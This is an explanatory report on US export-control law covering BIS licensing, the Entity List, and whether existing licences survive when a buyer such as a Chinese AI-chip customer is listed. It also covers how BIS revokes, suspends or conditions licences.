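# Reviewing export licences already granted to companies on the US Entity List

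## How export licences and the Entity List work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of civilian goods and of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. If BIS concludes that a foreign company is a security risk, it may add the company to the Entity List, a public register of foreign parties. Exports to listed parties need a licence, often in cases where they otherwise would not. Because a licence usually runs for four years, a company can be added to the list while its supplier still holds a valid licence to ship to it.

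The main powers of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). They include the power to regulate exports and to keep a list of foreign persons who threaten US national security and foreign policy, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). BIS exercises both powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover shipments out of the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

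### Three lawful ways out

An exporter can lawfully ship goods from the US in one of three ways. Many goods need no licence for a given destination and buyer. Others qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission that any exporter may use if the shipment meets its conditions. For the rest, the exporter must apply for an individual licence. Which of these applies depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The requirement can therefore change overnight for the same goods, for example when the recipient is added to the Entity List.

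BIS's *Part 750*, the part of the EAR on licence applications, gives the agency nine days to approve an application, announce that it intends to deny it, return it because no licence is needed, or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. BIS treats silence as no objection. If the departments disagree, the dispute can go to two committees in turn, then to a board chaired by the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the President. The process should take no more than 90 days, but time spent on some steps, such as a check on the recipient abroad, doesn't count.

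BIS can also return an application without action, which is neither an approval nor a denial. It does this when an application has a serious deficiency that the agency cannot correct. BIS has published licensing totals that combine returned applications with denials and revocations.

### What a licence fixes

An individual licence covers only the items, end uses and parties that the exporter described in the application, and BIS may attach conditions, such as a duty to report. For physical goods, it also sets a quantity and a dollar value. The exporter may exceed the value by up to 10 per cent unless the licence specifies otherwise, but may not ship more units than BIS approved. The exporter needs further permission to add an end user, but not for small changes such as a lower price or a customer's new address in the same country. If a company on the licence changes ownership, the exporter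 should file a new application.

The licensee, who holds the licence, is normally the exporter. The foreign customer is named on the licence as a party but does not hold it. If BIS revokes an American chipmaker's licence, for example, the customer is affected because its supplier can no longer ship under that licence. The licensee is responsible for the proper use of the licence and must tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them.

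Licences usually last four years, though BIS will consider a longer term where, for example, the sale is part of a multi-year project. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. A revocation can stop only the unshipped balance, which is the part of the authorised quantity that the exporter has not yet sent. Applicants have to estimate in good faith how much they will want to sell over the whole term, and BIS acknowledges in *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls*, a summary of its China licensing from 2018 to 2023, that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of licences. The figure on a licence is therefore a maximum and a poor guide to actual trade.

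### What listing a company does

BIS first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. It has since widened the grounds for listing to cover conduct contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. BIS's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* allows a party to be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it has been involved in such conduct, is involved now, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A company can meet this test without having broken US export law. The number of Chinese entities on the list grew from 218 in 2018 to 787 at the end of 2023.

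Listing has three effects. The first is a licence requirement, whose scope depends on the company's entry. Many entries cover every item subject to the EAR, including everyday goods that other Chinese buyers can get without a licence, while some cover only certain items. The requirement applies whenever the listed company is a purchaser, intermediate consignee, ultimate consignee or end user, so using a listed freight forwarder as an intermediary triggers it.

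Under BIS's general rule, listing also rules out nearly all licence exceptions. The remaining exceptions are narrow, and one covers items that keep civil aircraft safe at listed Indian and Pakistani entities.

Finally, each entry states a licence review policy, the published standard officials use to judge applications. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) describes a presumption of denial as the most common policy. The main alternative is case-by-case review, and a company may face different standards for different goods. For example, Sichuan University has case-by-case review for all items, and BIS has approved components for tumour and infectious-disease treatments at its hospital.

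American firms may buy from companies on the Entity List. They may also sell to a listed company, but they need a licence if the company's entry covers the item. BIS wrote in its summary of China licensing that the list "is not an embargo", but BIS treats any transaction with a listed party as a "red flag", a warning sign that calls for extra care.

### Who decides

The End-User Review Committee decides whether to add, remove or modify entries on the Entity List. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a change, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing or modifying an entry takes a unanimous one. A single department can therefore block a more lenient review policy for a listed company, although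 another member can appeal to the higher committees or the President. A listed company may request its own removal, but its entry still applies while the request is pending.

The committee decides who is on the list and on what terms. Its member departments also review licence applications, but through a separate procedure. Each licence has its own holder, quantities and dates.

BIS can also restrict exports to a buyer without adding it to the Entity List. It can send an exporter an "is informed" letter to say that specific goods now need a licence for a named customer or use. Unlike a listing, the letter binds only the exporter who receives it.

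Entity List restrictions traditionally cover a listed company and its branches, but not legally separate affiliates unless BIS lists them too. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed entities. BIS suspended the rule that November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. For now, an exporter can hold a licence naming an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company.

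### Goods made outside the United States

A foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to some goods that companies make abroad with US technology, software or equipment. For example, if a factory in Asia tests components on American machines and sells them to a phone maker covered by such a rule, the sale can need a BIS licence even if the components never enter the United States.

BIS applied a rule of this kind to the telecoms company Huawei in August 2020. Under it, BIS approved licences for exercise equipment and office furniture, as well as touchscreen sensors that Chinese suppliers also sold. An American company could need a licence to send test equipment to a third firm if it knew that the firm would use the equipment on products for Huawei. Such an application counts as involving Huawei even though Huawei receives none of the items. Partly for this reason, the dollar totals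 for Huawei licences rose steeply after 2020. The totals also include foreign-made consumer goods that had previously been outside US control.

Most listed companies do not face these rules. BIS marks those that do with a numbered footnote in their entries, and the terms differ by footnote. Companies under footnote 1 can still receive foreign-made goods under a licence exception, while the text for footnote 4 provides only for a licence. Footnote 5 concerns chip-making equipment.

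### AI chips need a licence either way

Since October 2022 BIS has also controlled exports of advanced computing chips, and the machines that make them, to China as a whole. It tightened these controls in October 2023. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restates that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country in "Country Group D:5". That group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, and *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's reading of the same rule, confirms that it includes China. A separate foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies to destinations worldwide, so chips made outside the US can still be controlled.

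In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones to China and Macau. The exporter must meet conditions, including independent testing in a US laboratory before shipment. The change covers only exports from the United States. Reexports and transfers of the same chips still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). In November 2026, however, BIS added a licence requirement for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

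An AI chip needs a licence under the country-wide controls whether or not the buyer is listed. Listing the buyer adds the review policy in the company's own entry, which officials apply alongside the policy for the country. It also extends the licence requirement to less advanced goods that the country-wide controls don't cover. On this reading, the January 2026 change would do little to help a listed company that faces a presumption of denial.

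Country-wide controls also lead BIS to issue licences for sales to unlisted companies, because the controlled products need a licence for every Chinese buyer. Some of those companies may later be added to the Entity List. If a Chinese company can buy a product without a licence, there is no licence to revoke when the company is listed. The listing simply stops the sales, though a savings clause may exempt goods already in transit.

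### The Pentagon keeps a different list

News reports often use "blacklist" for both the Entity List and a separate Defense Department list. The department keeps its list under Section 1260H of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, which requires it to name "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. A company qualifies if it has ties to the Chinese military or contributes to China's defence industry under the policy of "military-civil fusion". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and cites an affiliation with China's industry ministry among the grounds for each. The June 2026 update expanded the list from roughly 130 entities to 188, according to ABC News' *Pentagon adds tech giant Alibaba, electric car maker BYD* (2026).

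The Pentagon's Section 1260H list mainly affects defence contracting. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has not been allowed to buy directly from companies on the list. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that neither the statute nor any related regulation independently bars exports to them. BIS has suggested in the past that if a buyer appears on a predecessor of this list, the exporter should check whether it is a "military end user", a category with its own licence requirement. But a Pentagon designation carries no licence review policy and does not put a company on the Entity List. The Pentagon removed ten companies or subsidiaries in June because they did not operate in the United States, so their removal does not mean it judged them to be safe customers.

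### Licences from before and after a listing

Public debate also tends to confuse licences issued before a company was listed with those issued afterwards. In a hypothetical case, an exporter gets a licence in March to send 10,000 H200 chips to an unlisted Chinese cloud company. By October it has shipped 4,000, and the End-User Review Committee adds the customer to the Entity List. The exporter now holds a licence issued before listing, with an unshipped balance of 6,000 chips. Officials approved it under the policy for China as a whole, when there was no finding against this buyer.

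Now suppose the exporter applies in November for another 5,000 chips. Officials know the customer is on the list and must apply the review policy in its entry. If they approve the application, they issue a licence after listing. A headline could fairly describe either licence as permission to supply a blacklisted company, but a critic of the first is asking why the government has not revisited an old decision, while a critic of the second is objecting to the review policy or to how officials applied it. Tightening the review policy would change the outcome of future applications, but it would not take back the 6,000 chips without some further step.

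Most of the published evidence concerns licences issued after listing. The figures that BIS released for 2018 to 2023 cover applications involving Chinese parties on the Entity List, and many of the approvals followed government policies set in 2019 and 2020 for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. The eight Huawei licences that BIS reported revoking in early 2024 were also issued after listing, since Huawei joined the list in 2019 and an ordinary four-year licence issued before then would have expired by the end of 2023.

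## What happens to an existing licence when the buyer is listed

The EAR do not clearly settle whether an exporter may keep using a licence after BIS adds the buyer to the Entity List. Listing rules usually make an exception for goods in transit, but only if they were shipped without an individual licence. Exporters who hold a licence must rely on general provisions, which can be read in two ways. The first is that the old licence stays valid until BIS revokes, suspends or changes it, and the second is that the listing creates a new requirement that the old licence cannot meet. The wording of the regulations fits the first reading better, though some of BIS's guidance supports the second.

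### Goods already on their way

A listing can take effect before most exporters have heard of it. Huawei's took effect on 16 May 2019, five days before its scheduled publication in the Federal Register, according to BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019), a rule that partly relaxed the listing. Some goods will already be in transit when a listing takes effect, so BIS includes a savings clause in its listing rules that lets certain shipments finish their journey under the old rules.

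The wording varies little from one rule to the next. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *exports restricted to 13 more entities*, a trade law firm's note on an ordinary round of listings, reproduces much the same text as the BIS Affiliates Rule of September 2025. On the day the rule takes effect, the goods must be aboard a carrier and on their way to a port, so a finished order in a warehouse doesn't qualify. The customer must also have ordered them already. In guidance on its 2022 Russia and Belarus rules, BIS accepted as proof of an order a purchase order, a written contract or other written evidence of an earlier agreement to buy specific items. The Affiliates Rule also gave exporters 30 days to complete the shipment.

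The clause covers only goods that could previously be exported under a licence exception or without a licence. It does not mention goods that were being exported under an individual licence.

### Does the old licence still count?

The first argument that an existing licence remains valid after the buyer is listed comes from the wording of the prohibition. General Prohibition Five, in part 736 of the EAR, forbids exporters from knowingly sending goods "without a license" to an end user that part 744 restricts. Section 744.16, which BIS's *Entity List* reproduces, has almost the same phrase, and section 744.11 requires a licence when a listed company is a party to the sale. An exporter whose licence already names the buyer has a licence, and nothing in this wording requires BIS to have issued it after the listing.

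The rule on the scope of a licence also helps the exporter. Section 750.7(a) of BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (Part 750) ties a licence to the items, parties and end uses in the application, not to the control that made the licence necessary. A licence to sell these goods to this buyer therefore arguably still covers the sale when a second control applies to it. Section 750.8 also lets BIS revoke any licence without notice, a power it would hardly need here if listing the buyer ended the licence automatically.

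Congress took a similar approach in ECRA in 2018. Section 1768 kept existing licences in force until the government modified, superseded, set aside or revoked them. However, that section dealt with the move from an old statute to a new one, and a government lawyer could argue that a listing "supersedes" a licence.

The case for requiring a new licence rests on the purpose of the Entity List. BIS describes the list's requirements as "supplemental to those found elsewhere in the EAR". When BIS lists a company that is buying AI chips, officials have not yet reviewed the sale under the policy in the company's entry. On this view, the old licence meets the China-wide requirement but not the Entity List one.

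BIS's *Huawei Entity List Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, last updated in December 2020, gives this view some support. It states that all exports to Huawei outside the savings clause "will require a license", and that officials will review applications under a presumption of denial. It makes no exception for exporters who already had a licence. But BIS may not have had them in mind, and an exporter with a valid licence can argue that it already has what the guidance requires.

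A special provision for Russia and Belarus also suggests that an existing licence does not automatically satisfy every later control. It applies to exporters whose licences help companies sell or remove assets in those countries. If BIS later controls more types of goods, these exporters may add them to an existing licence, within its original limits. BIS would have had little reason to write this provision if existing licences already satisfied the new controls. The comparison is imperfect because the provision adds goods that BIS had not approved, whereas a listed buyer's licence already names both the buyer and the goods.

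The provision that calls for a new application after a change of ownership also covers "any other change in legal status". Because the phrase appears in a passage on name changes, mergers and acquisitions, it more naturally means a change to the company's corporate form, though it could be read to include a listing.

The savings clause covers goods that lose their eligibility to move without an individual licence. Goods with such a licence never relied on that eligibility, so BIS probably left them out because they were still authorised to move. The clause can also be read as a complete list of what may continue, in which case licensed goods must stop. But that reading would let a shipment of office printers that nobody at BIS had reviewed complete its voyage, while stopping one that officials had examined and approved.

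The survival reading also has an odd result, because the most sensitive goods may be the ones that keep moving after a listing. The listing would immediately stop new sales of office printers to the buyer, but sales of AI chips could continue under an old licence until BIS stepped in. The government can avoid this by revoking the licence when it lists the buyer.

Law firms have published detailed commentary on recent Entity List rules, but it does not settle what happens to an existing licence when the buyer is listed. Covington's guide to the Affiliates Rule explains the savings clause but does not discuss individual licences that exporters already hold. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* lists questions that BIS had left open, such as how officials will judge an application if nobody can establish who owns the buyer, but does not include the fate of existing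 licences among them.

The stronger reading of the text is that an existing licence survives the buyer's listing, but an exporter would take a risk by relying on that reading. BIS can enforce the Entity List under strict liability, so it can penalise an exporter who did not know the sale was unlawful. A bank also commits a violation if it finances a shipment that it knows breaks the rules. A cautious exporter would pause and ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which the regulations require within 30 days.

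### When the licence itself gives the answer

In some cases the exporter can find the answer in the licence's conditions. BIS could, for example, require shipments to stop if any party is added to the Entity List.

The regulations also treat a licence as void from the day BIS issued it if anyone made a false or misleading statement in the application or concealed a material fact. Suppose a buyer planned all along to resell the chips but told its supplier that it would use them in its own data centre, and the supplier repeated this to BIS. The licence would be void on either reading, even if BIS never revoked it.

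However, a listing alone doesn't prove that anyone lied, since a risk of future misconduct is enough for BIS to list a company. In November 2026 BIS added the Singapore-based data-centre company Megaspeed and six other companies in South-East Asia, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule contains no finding that a diversion had occurred. The entries cover all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Bonifacic's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* (2026) reported that no American company, including Nvidia, could sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence. This usual description of a listing leaves open whether a licence granted before the listing would be enough.

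The two readings also differ over what happens when BIS removes a company from the list. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) removed Arrow China Electronics Trading, a Chinese electronics distributor, about a month after it was listed. BIS had received more information about the company, along with commitments to improve its compliance. If older licences remain valid after a listing, exporters could have kept using any that named Arrow China during that month. If they don't, an exporter would have had to stop, and might have been unsure after the removal whether its licence was valid again. BIS's general guidance is that a removal lifts only the requirements that the listing imposed. This suggests that the exporter could resume, but the guidance does not directly address older licences.

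### A worked example: 1,000 servers

Suppose an American manufacturer has a four-year licence to sell 1,000 AI servers to a Chinese cloud company. It has delivered 400, 50 are at sea, and the remaining 550 are in its American warehouse when BIS lists the buyer for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. For comparison, the last column of the table shows what would happen to ordinary servers that needed no licence before the listing.

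| Servers | Old licence survives | New licence needed | No licence needed before the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 delivered | Buyer keeps them | Buyer keeps them | Buyer keeps them |
| 50 at sea | May continue | Outside the savings clause, so in doubt | May continue under the savings clause |
| 550 in the warehouse | May ship until the licence expires or BIS acts | Must wait for a new licence | Must wait for a licence |

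The listing does not undo the delivery of the first 400 servers. Under the approach BIS took with Huawei, the buyer may still pay for them and may return a faulty server to the manufacturer, but the manufacturer would then need a licence to send the repaired machine back. The buyer would also need a licence to transfer servers to another company in China, because the listing covers transfers within the country.

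The 50 servers at sea are the hardest to classify. On the survival reading, the licence still covers them. On the new-licence reading, the savings clause doesn't protect them, because they were not travelling under a licence exception or licence-free. The manufacturer could still argue that it lawfully exported the servers when they left the United States, before the listing, and that a later rule cannot make that export unlawful. This argument is reasonable, but the manufacturer would want BIS to confirm it before the ship docked. On either reading, BIS can order a carrier to unload or return goods already under way.

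In practice, the difference mainly affects the 550 servers not yet shipped. If the licence survives, the manufacturer may ship them all unless the government acts to stop it. If the manufacturer needs a new licence, shipments stop the day the buyer is listed, and officials review the application with a presumption of denial.

### Huawei's temporary general licence

BIS can ease the restrictions of a listing by issuing a temporary general licence, a published permission that any exporter who meets its terms may use without applying for approval. Unlike a savings clause, it can cover new transactions as well as goods in transit.

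BIS issued one for Huawei on 20 May 2019, four days after the listing took effect. It covered Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States, and initially lasted until 19 August. Exporters could use it for four purposes:

- maintaining networks and equipment that were already in full operation, under contracts signed by 16 May 2019
- supporting Huawei handsets that had been on sale by the same date
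- telling Huawei about security flaws in its products
- working with Huawei on 5G standards in recognised international bodies

Before each export under the general licence, the exporter had to certify in writing that the transaction qualified, and keep the certification on file. A phone company could keep getting software patches for its existing Huawei network, but its supplier could not use the licence to help it build a new one.

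For these four purposes, BIS partly restored the rules that had applied on 15 May 2019. Exporters could again send software updates that had needed no licence on that date, but items that had needed a licence for China still needed one.

The effect on older individual licences was again unclear. BIS mentioned licence exceptions and licence-free exports only as examples of what it was restoring, so an exporter with an older licence could argue that it was usable again for the four purposes. BIS's March 2020 extension of the *Temporary General License* weakened this argument by limiting the permission to items that had been eligible to move without a licence, or under a licence exception, before 16 May 2019.

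BIS extended the general licence five times beyond its original 90 days. In August 2019 it moved the end date to 18 November and added another 46 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List. The final extension, *Temporary General License* (2020), moved the end date to 13 August 2020. Exporters thus had nearly 15 months to support existing equipment, although BIS never authorised more than about three months at a time.

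### Buyers restricted through their owners

The Affiliates Rule would allow a listing to affect licences that name a different company. To apply the 50 per cent threshold, BIS adds together the stakes of all listed owners. In the agency's example, one listed company owns 35 per cent of a firm and another owns 15 per cent, so the firm reaches the threshold and is subject to the stricter of the two owners' terms. If that firm owns half of another company, the restrictions also apply to that company.

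Only ownership counts towards the threshold. If a listed company controls a firm's board but owns 40 per cent of its shares, the rule does not automatically cover the firm, though BIS would expect the exporter to investigate. If an exporter knows that a buyer has a listed owner but cannot find out the size of the owner's stake, the exporter must resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or find an available exception before shipping.

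BIS gave exporters two forms of transitional relief, the 30-day savings clause and a temporary general licence, but neither dealt directly with individual licences they already held. The general licence mainly covered shipments to allied countries and to joint ventures with companies based in the United States or those countries. It removed only the requirement that came from the affiliate's listed owners, so an exporter still needed any licence that the goods required for other reasons. BIS therefore treated the two requirements as separate, which gives some support to the new-licence reading. But an exporter covered by the general licence could have avoided the dispute by using its old licence to meet the China-wide requirement and the general licence to meet the new one.

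The effect on an existing licence also depends on how the buyer came under the rule. If a listed company buys half of the customer, the customer has changed ownership, and Part 750 already calls for a new licence application. If BIS instead lists a company that has owned the customer all along, the ownership hasn't changed, and the same two readings are possible. The exporter may also take longer to notice the listing, because the customer's own name never appears on the list. While the rule is in force, an exporter with a four-year licence would need to keep checking who owns its customer.

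The rule was in force for six weeks, from 29 September 2025 until BIS suspended it on 10 November after trade talks between the United States and China. Covington notes that the suspension applied to affiliates everywhere, including those with no connection to China. The rule would have returned automatically on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension by two months in a notice published the day before. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce. On the day of BIS's notice, China announced that it would also extend its suspension of trade and investment restrictions on certain American companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).

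Unless BIS acts again, the Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends on 10 January 2027. Its original transitional terms would not help exporters then, because the savings clause covers only goods that were in transit on 29 September 2025 and the general licence was due to expire on 1 December 2025. BIS would have to write new terms to give exporters a grace period.

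## How BIS revokes, suspends or changes a single licence

If a licence remains valid after the buyer is listed, BIS has to act on the licence itself to stop further shipments. Its broadest power is in section 750.8(a) of the EAR, which makes every licence subject to "revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS does not have to show that anyone broke the rules, and it can use the power whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. It also has narrower powers for cases such as goods at sea or a false statement in an application. None of these powers lets BIS take back goods that a buyer in China already has.

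### Ending, pausing or trimming a licence

The American manufacturer in the example has a licence for 1,000 AI servers, of which 400 have arrived, 50 are at sea and 550 are in its warehouse. A revocation would end its permission to ship the 550, a suspension would pause it, and a revision would change the licence's terms, for example by lowering the quantity. Because BIS can act "in part", it could also cancel permission for only the most powerful model on the licence.

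"Without notice" means that BIS need not warn the exporter beforehand. The exporter usually learns of the decision from a letter, but section 750.8 does not prescribe the letter's form, set a grace period or require BIS to give reasons. When BIS intends to refuse a licence application, Part 750 requires several steps that section 750.8 does not. Officials must write to the applicant within five days of deciding. They must give the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision as far as national security allows, and any changes that would make them reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond.

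Section 750.8 sets no maximum length for a suspension, and nothing in Part 750 adds the lost months to the licence's term. A long suspension can therefore use up much of a four-year licence. The exporter may ask for an extension while the licence is still valid, but BIS decides such requests case by case.

The eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* classes revocation and suspension as preventive measures, which BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* distinguishes from sanctions for violations. An exporter can therefore lose a licence because officials have changed their minds about the customer. BIS used this power against Huawei in 2024, when it revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to supply the company.

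One ground for revocation does depend on wrongdoing. If a court convicts someone under certain statutes, BIS may revoke any licence in which that person had an interest at the time of conviction, and may bar them from applying for new ones for up to ten years.

### The limit that BIS removed in 2011

Until March 2011, the regulation's wording gave BIS a narrower power. The earlier text, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Revocation or suspension of licenses*, let BIS act without notice when it knew that someone had violated the EAR or was about to. It also required the exporter to return a revoked licence to BIS immediately or face sanctions. BIS can now issue licences electronically, and the exporter only has to keep the records.

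The old limit would matter a great deal for a newly listed buyer, because a company can be listed without having broken any US export law. Suppose the End-User Review Committee lists the cloud company in the example because its research helps the Chinese military. The manufacturer has shipped only what its licence allows, and nobody has violated the EAR. BIS would have struggled to justify revoking the licence under the old text, but the present text does not require a violation.

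In the Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations* (2011), BIS gave two reasons for the change. It wanted the rule for licences to match the one for licence exceptions, and it wanted to be able to stop a licensed export if the government later found a reason to prevent it, such as a foreign policy concern. The second reason closely fits cases where a buyer is added to the Entity List after a licence is granted, since officials have approved the sale and then changed their view of the buyer.

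BIS called the amendment a clarification, which implies that it thought it already had the wider power, but the amendment looks more like an extension of that power. BIS's own summary of the old rule treated a violation as the condition for revoking a licence at all. The old wording could, however, be read as requiring a violation only when BIS acted without notice, in which case BIS could already have revoked other licences if it gave notice first.

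The change took effect on 2 March 2011, five days before publication. BIS did not ask for public comment, arguing that the rule concerned military and foreign affairs and that a delay might let through exports the government wanted to prevent. Every licence in use today was issued after the amendment. An exporter might still challenge a particular revocation in court, but would find it hard to argue that BIS had changed the terms after issuing the licence.

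Under the eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, BIS may also revise, suspend or revoke a licence exception without notice, but the rule now states a purpose, "to protect U.S. national security or foreign policy interests". Section 750.8(a) names no purpose, so its text gives BIS more discretion over a licence granted to one exporter than over an exception open to many. The difference probably matters little in practice, because officials could give a national security reason for almost any decision about a Chinese buyer of AI chips.

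BIS can also withdraw an exception by informing an exporter directly, if the United States must do so to meet its obligations under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. It can instead let the exporter keep the exception but require notice before each use. These powers matter mostly for exports to buyers who are not on the Entity List, since listing already rules out nearly all exceptions.

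BIS must still show that a violation is imminent to use a different tool, the temporary denial order, which it may issue when the public interest requires it to prevent that violation. The order can bar a named person or company from exporting or receiving anything subject to the EAR, and can suspend or revoke any outstanding licence in which that party has an interest. If BIS caught a buyer preparing to smuggle servers to a third party, a denial order would stop far more than revoking one supplier's licence would. BIS would have trouble meeting the test if the buyer posed only a long-term risk.

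### Stopping a shipment in transit

Section 750.8(a) also allows BIS to stop an export at any stage and to order the return or unloading of goods already under way. Under BIS's *Return or unloading of cargo*, officials from the agency's Office of Export Enforcement send the order to the carrier. "Carrier" covers the owner, charterer, agent or master of a ship, a connecting airline, and anyone else in charge of the cargo, in the United States or abroad. Giving a copy to any one of them counts as notice to the carrier.

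The order can require the carrier to unload the goods for inspection or return them to the United States. It can also tell the carrier to unload them at a port on the way and put them in custody under a bond, so that they do not enter any country's commerce without BIS's approval. For the 50 servers at sea, an order to the ship's agent in Singapore could keep them in a bonded warehouse there while officials decide what to do.

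The manufacturer might object that BIS may use the cargo rule only to ensure compliance with export law, and that its export was lawful when the ship sailed. BIS has the stronger argument if it has also revoked the licence. Section 750.8(a) mentions preventing an unauthorised export only as an example of when officials might stop a shipment, and the power to recall goods comes directly after the power to revoke.

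The power lasts only while a carrier has the goods, which may be several weeks for servers on a ship but only a day or so for chips sent by air. It doesn't help with software or technical data that the exporter sends electronically, because there is no cargo to unload.

### False statements in the application

A licence that rests on false information is void from the start under section 750.7(a), so BIS does not need to revoke it. Revocation affects only future shipments, so if BIS revokes the manufacturer's licence, the delivery of the first 400 servers remains lawful. But if the licence was void, the manufacturer shipped those servers without a licence, and BIS can seek penalties for the shipments, although it still cannot retrieve the servers.

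An exporter that unknowingly passed on a customer's lie is in the same position, but it would not face criminal punishment, because that requires a wilful violation. The criminal penalty for an individual can reach 20 years in prison.

A true statement that later becomes false is harder to classify. Suppose the buyer honestly planned to use the servers in its own data centre, but a year later decides to resell them. The exporter did not obtain the licence through a falsehood, so the licence is probably not void. However, BIS treats everything the parties told it as a continuing statement, and anyone who learns that a material fact or intention has changed, or may change, must tell the agency in writing immediately. An exporter that learned of the resale plan would therefore have to report it, even though BIS might then revoke the licence. If the exporter kept quiet and went on shipping, it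 would commit a violation itself.

### Adding and enforcing conditions

Officials who are uneasy about a sale can approve it with conditions. A reviewing department may recommend approval on certain terms, which BIS then asks the applicant to accept. The time this takes does not count towards the 90-day limit. In harder cases, BIS first says that it intends to refuse the application and identifies the restrictions that would make it reconsider. The applicant may then have to persuade its foreign customer to agree to them.

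BIS can use conditions to narrow almost any part of a licence. Approved end users may normally pass goods to each other if the licence names them and their locations, but BIS could forbid this. On a licence for technology, it could exclude the buyer's employees from particular countries. It can also require a step before shipment, such as the independent laboratory test for H200 chips.

After approval, BIS can add a condition by revising the licence, and section 750.8(a) does not require the exporter's consent. BIS can also propose new terms when an exporter wants more than a minor change, because the exporter must then apply for a replacement licence. If the exporter needs no such change, BIS would have to revise the licence to add a condition. An exporter who receives a replacement must keep both it and the original.

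The exporter must comply with every condition except those directed at another party. If the licence requires it, the exporter must also get written acknowledgement from each party that has conditions to meet. The acknowledgement gives BIS evidence that a foreign buyer knew the terms. Any party that breaks a condition violates the EAR.

Some licence conditions continue to bind the buyer after delivery. If the goods become eligible for a licence exception or no longer need a licence, Part 750 releases exporters from the conditions, along with foreign consignees who agreed to them. It has no similar release for a licence that BIS revokes. Revocation would therefore probably stop shipment of the 550 servers in the warehouse but leave the buyer bound by its promises about the 400 it already has.

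BIS would find it harder to impose a new condition on those 400 servers, because the buyer never agreed to it. But it could revise the licence so that the manufacturer may ship more servers only if the buyer accepts the new condition for all the servers, including those 400. This works while the buyer still wants something from the manufacturer, so BIS has more leverage when many servers remain unshipped.

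Officials also need to know whether the buyer is complying. Part 750 provides for checks on a buyer before approval, and if the buyer or its government prevents one, officials take that into account in deciding the application. Part 750 has no corresponding procedure for checks after delivery. Officials have to get some of the information from the companies. A licence condition may require the buyer or the exporter to file reports, and exporters must keep their shipping records and report changed facts. The EAR also encourage companies to disclose violations. When BIS sets a penalty, it counts voluntary disclosure in a company's favour and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against it.

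A supplier that maintains the servers is more likely to notice if the buyer has moved them. If the supplier learns that the buyer has diverted them in violation of the licence, it is no longer allowed to service them. These rules are less useful once the buyer stops dealing with the supplier, because the buyer can then move or resell the servers without the supplier noticing.

### "Is informed" letters and other warnings

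BIS sends exporters several kinds of letter about risky customers, and news reports do not always distinguish between them. BIS's *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk* (2024) describes four kinds.

| Communication | Content | What the recipient should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Supplier list" letter | Names of foreign parties that may divert goods, whether or not the recipient has dealt with them | Look for red flags and resolve them before shipping |
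| Project Guardian request | A request to watch for a certain party or for inquiries about a certain product | Refuse or pause the order and contact BIS |
| "Red flag" letter | A warning that a customer may have illegally passed on goods of the same type | Resolve the concern, or else decline the sale or apply for a licence |
| "Is informed" letter | A new licence requirement for specified goods, parties or activities | Apply for a licence before going ahead |

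Only the "is informed" letter creates a licence requirement. It also states the policy officials will use to judge applications, and BIS can punish an exporter for ignoring the letter just as it can for breaking any other licence requirement. A "red flag" letter lets the exporter decide whether to ship, but if the exporter ships without resolving the concern, BIS will treat that as an aggravating factor in any later case.

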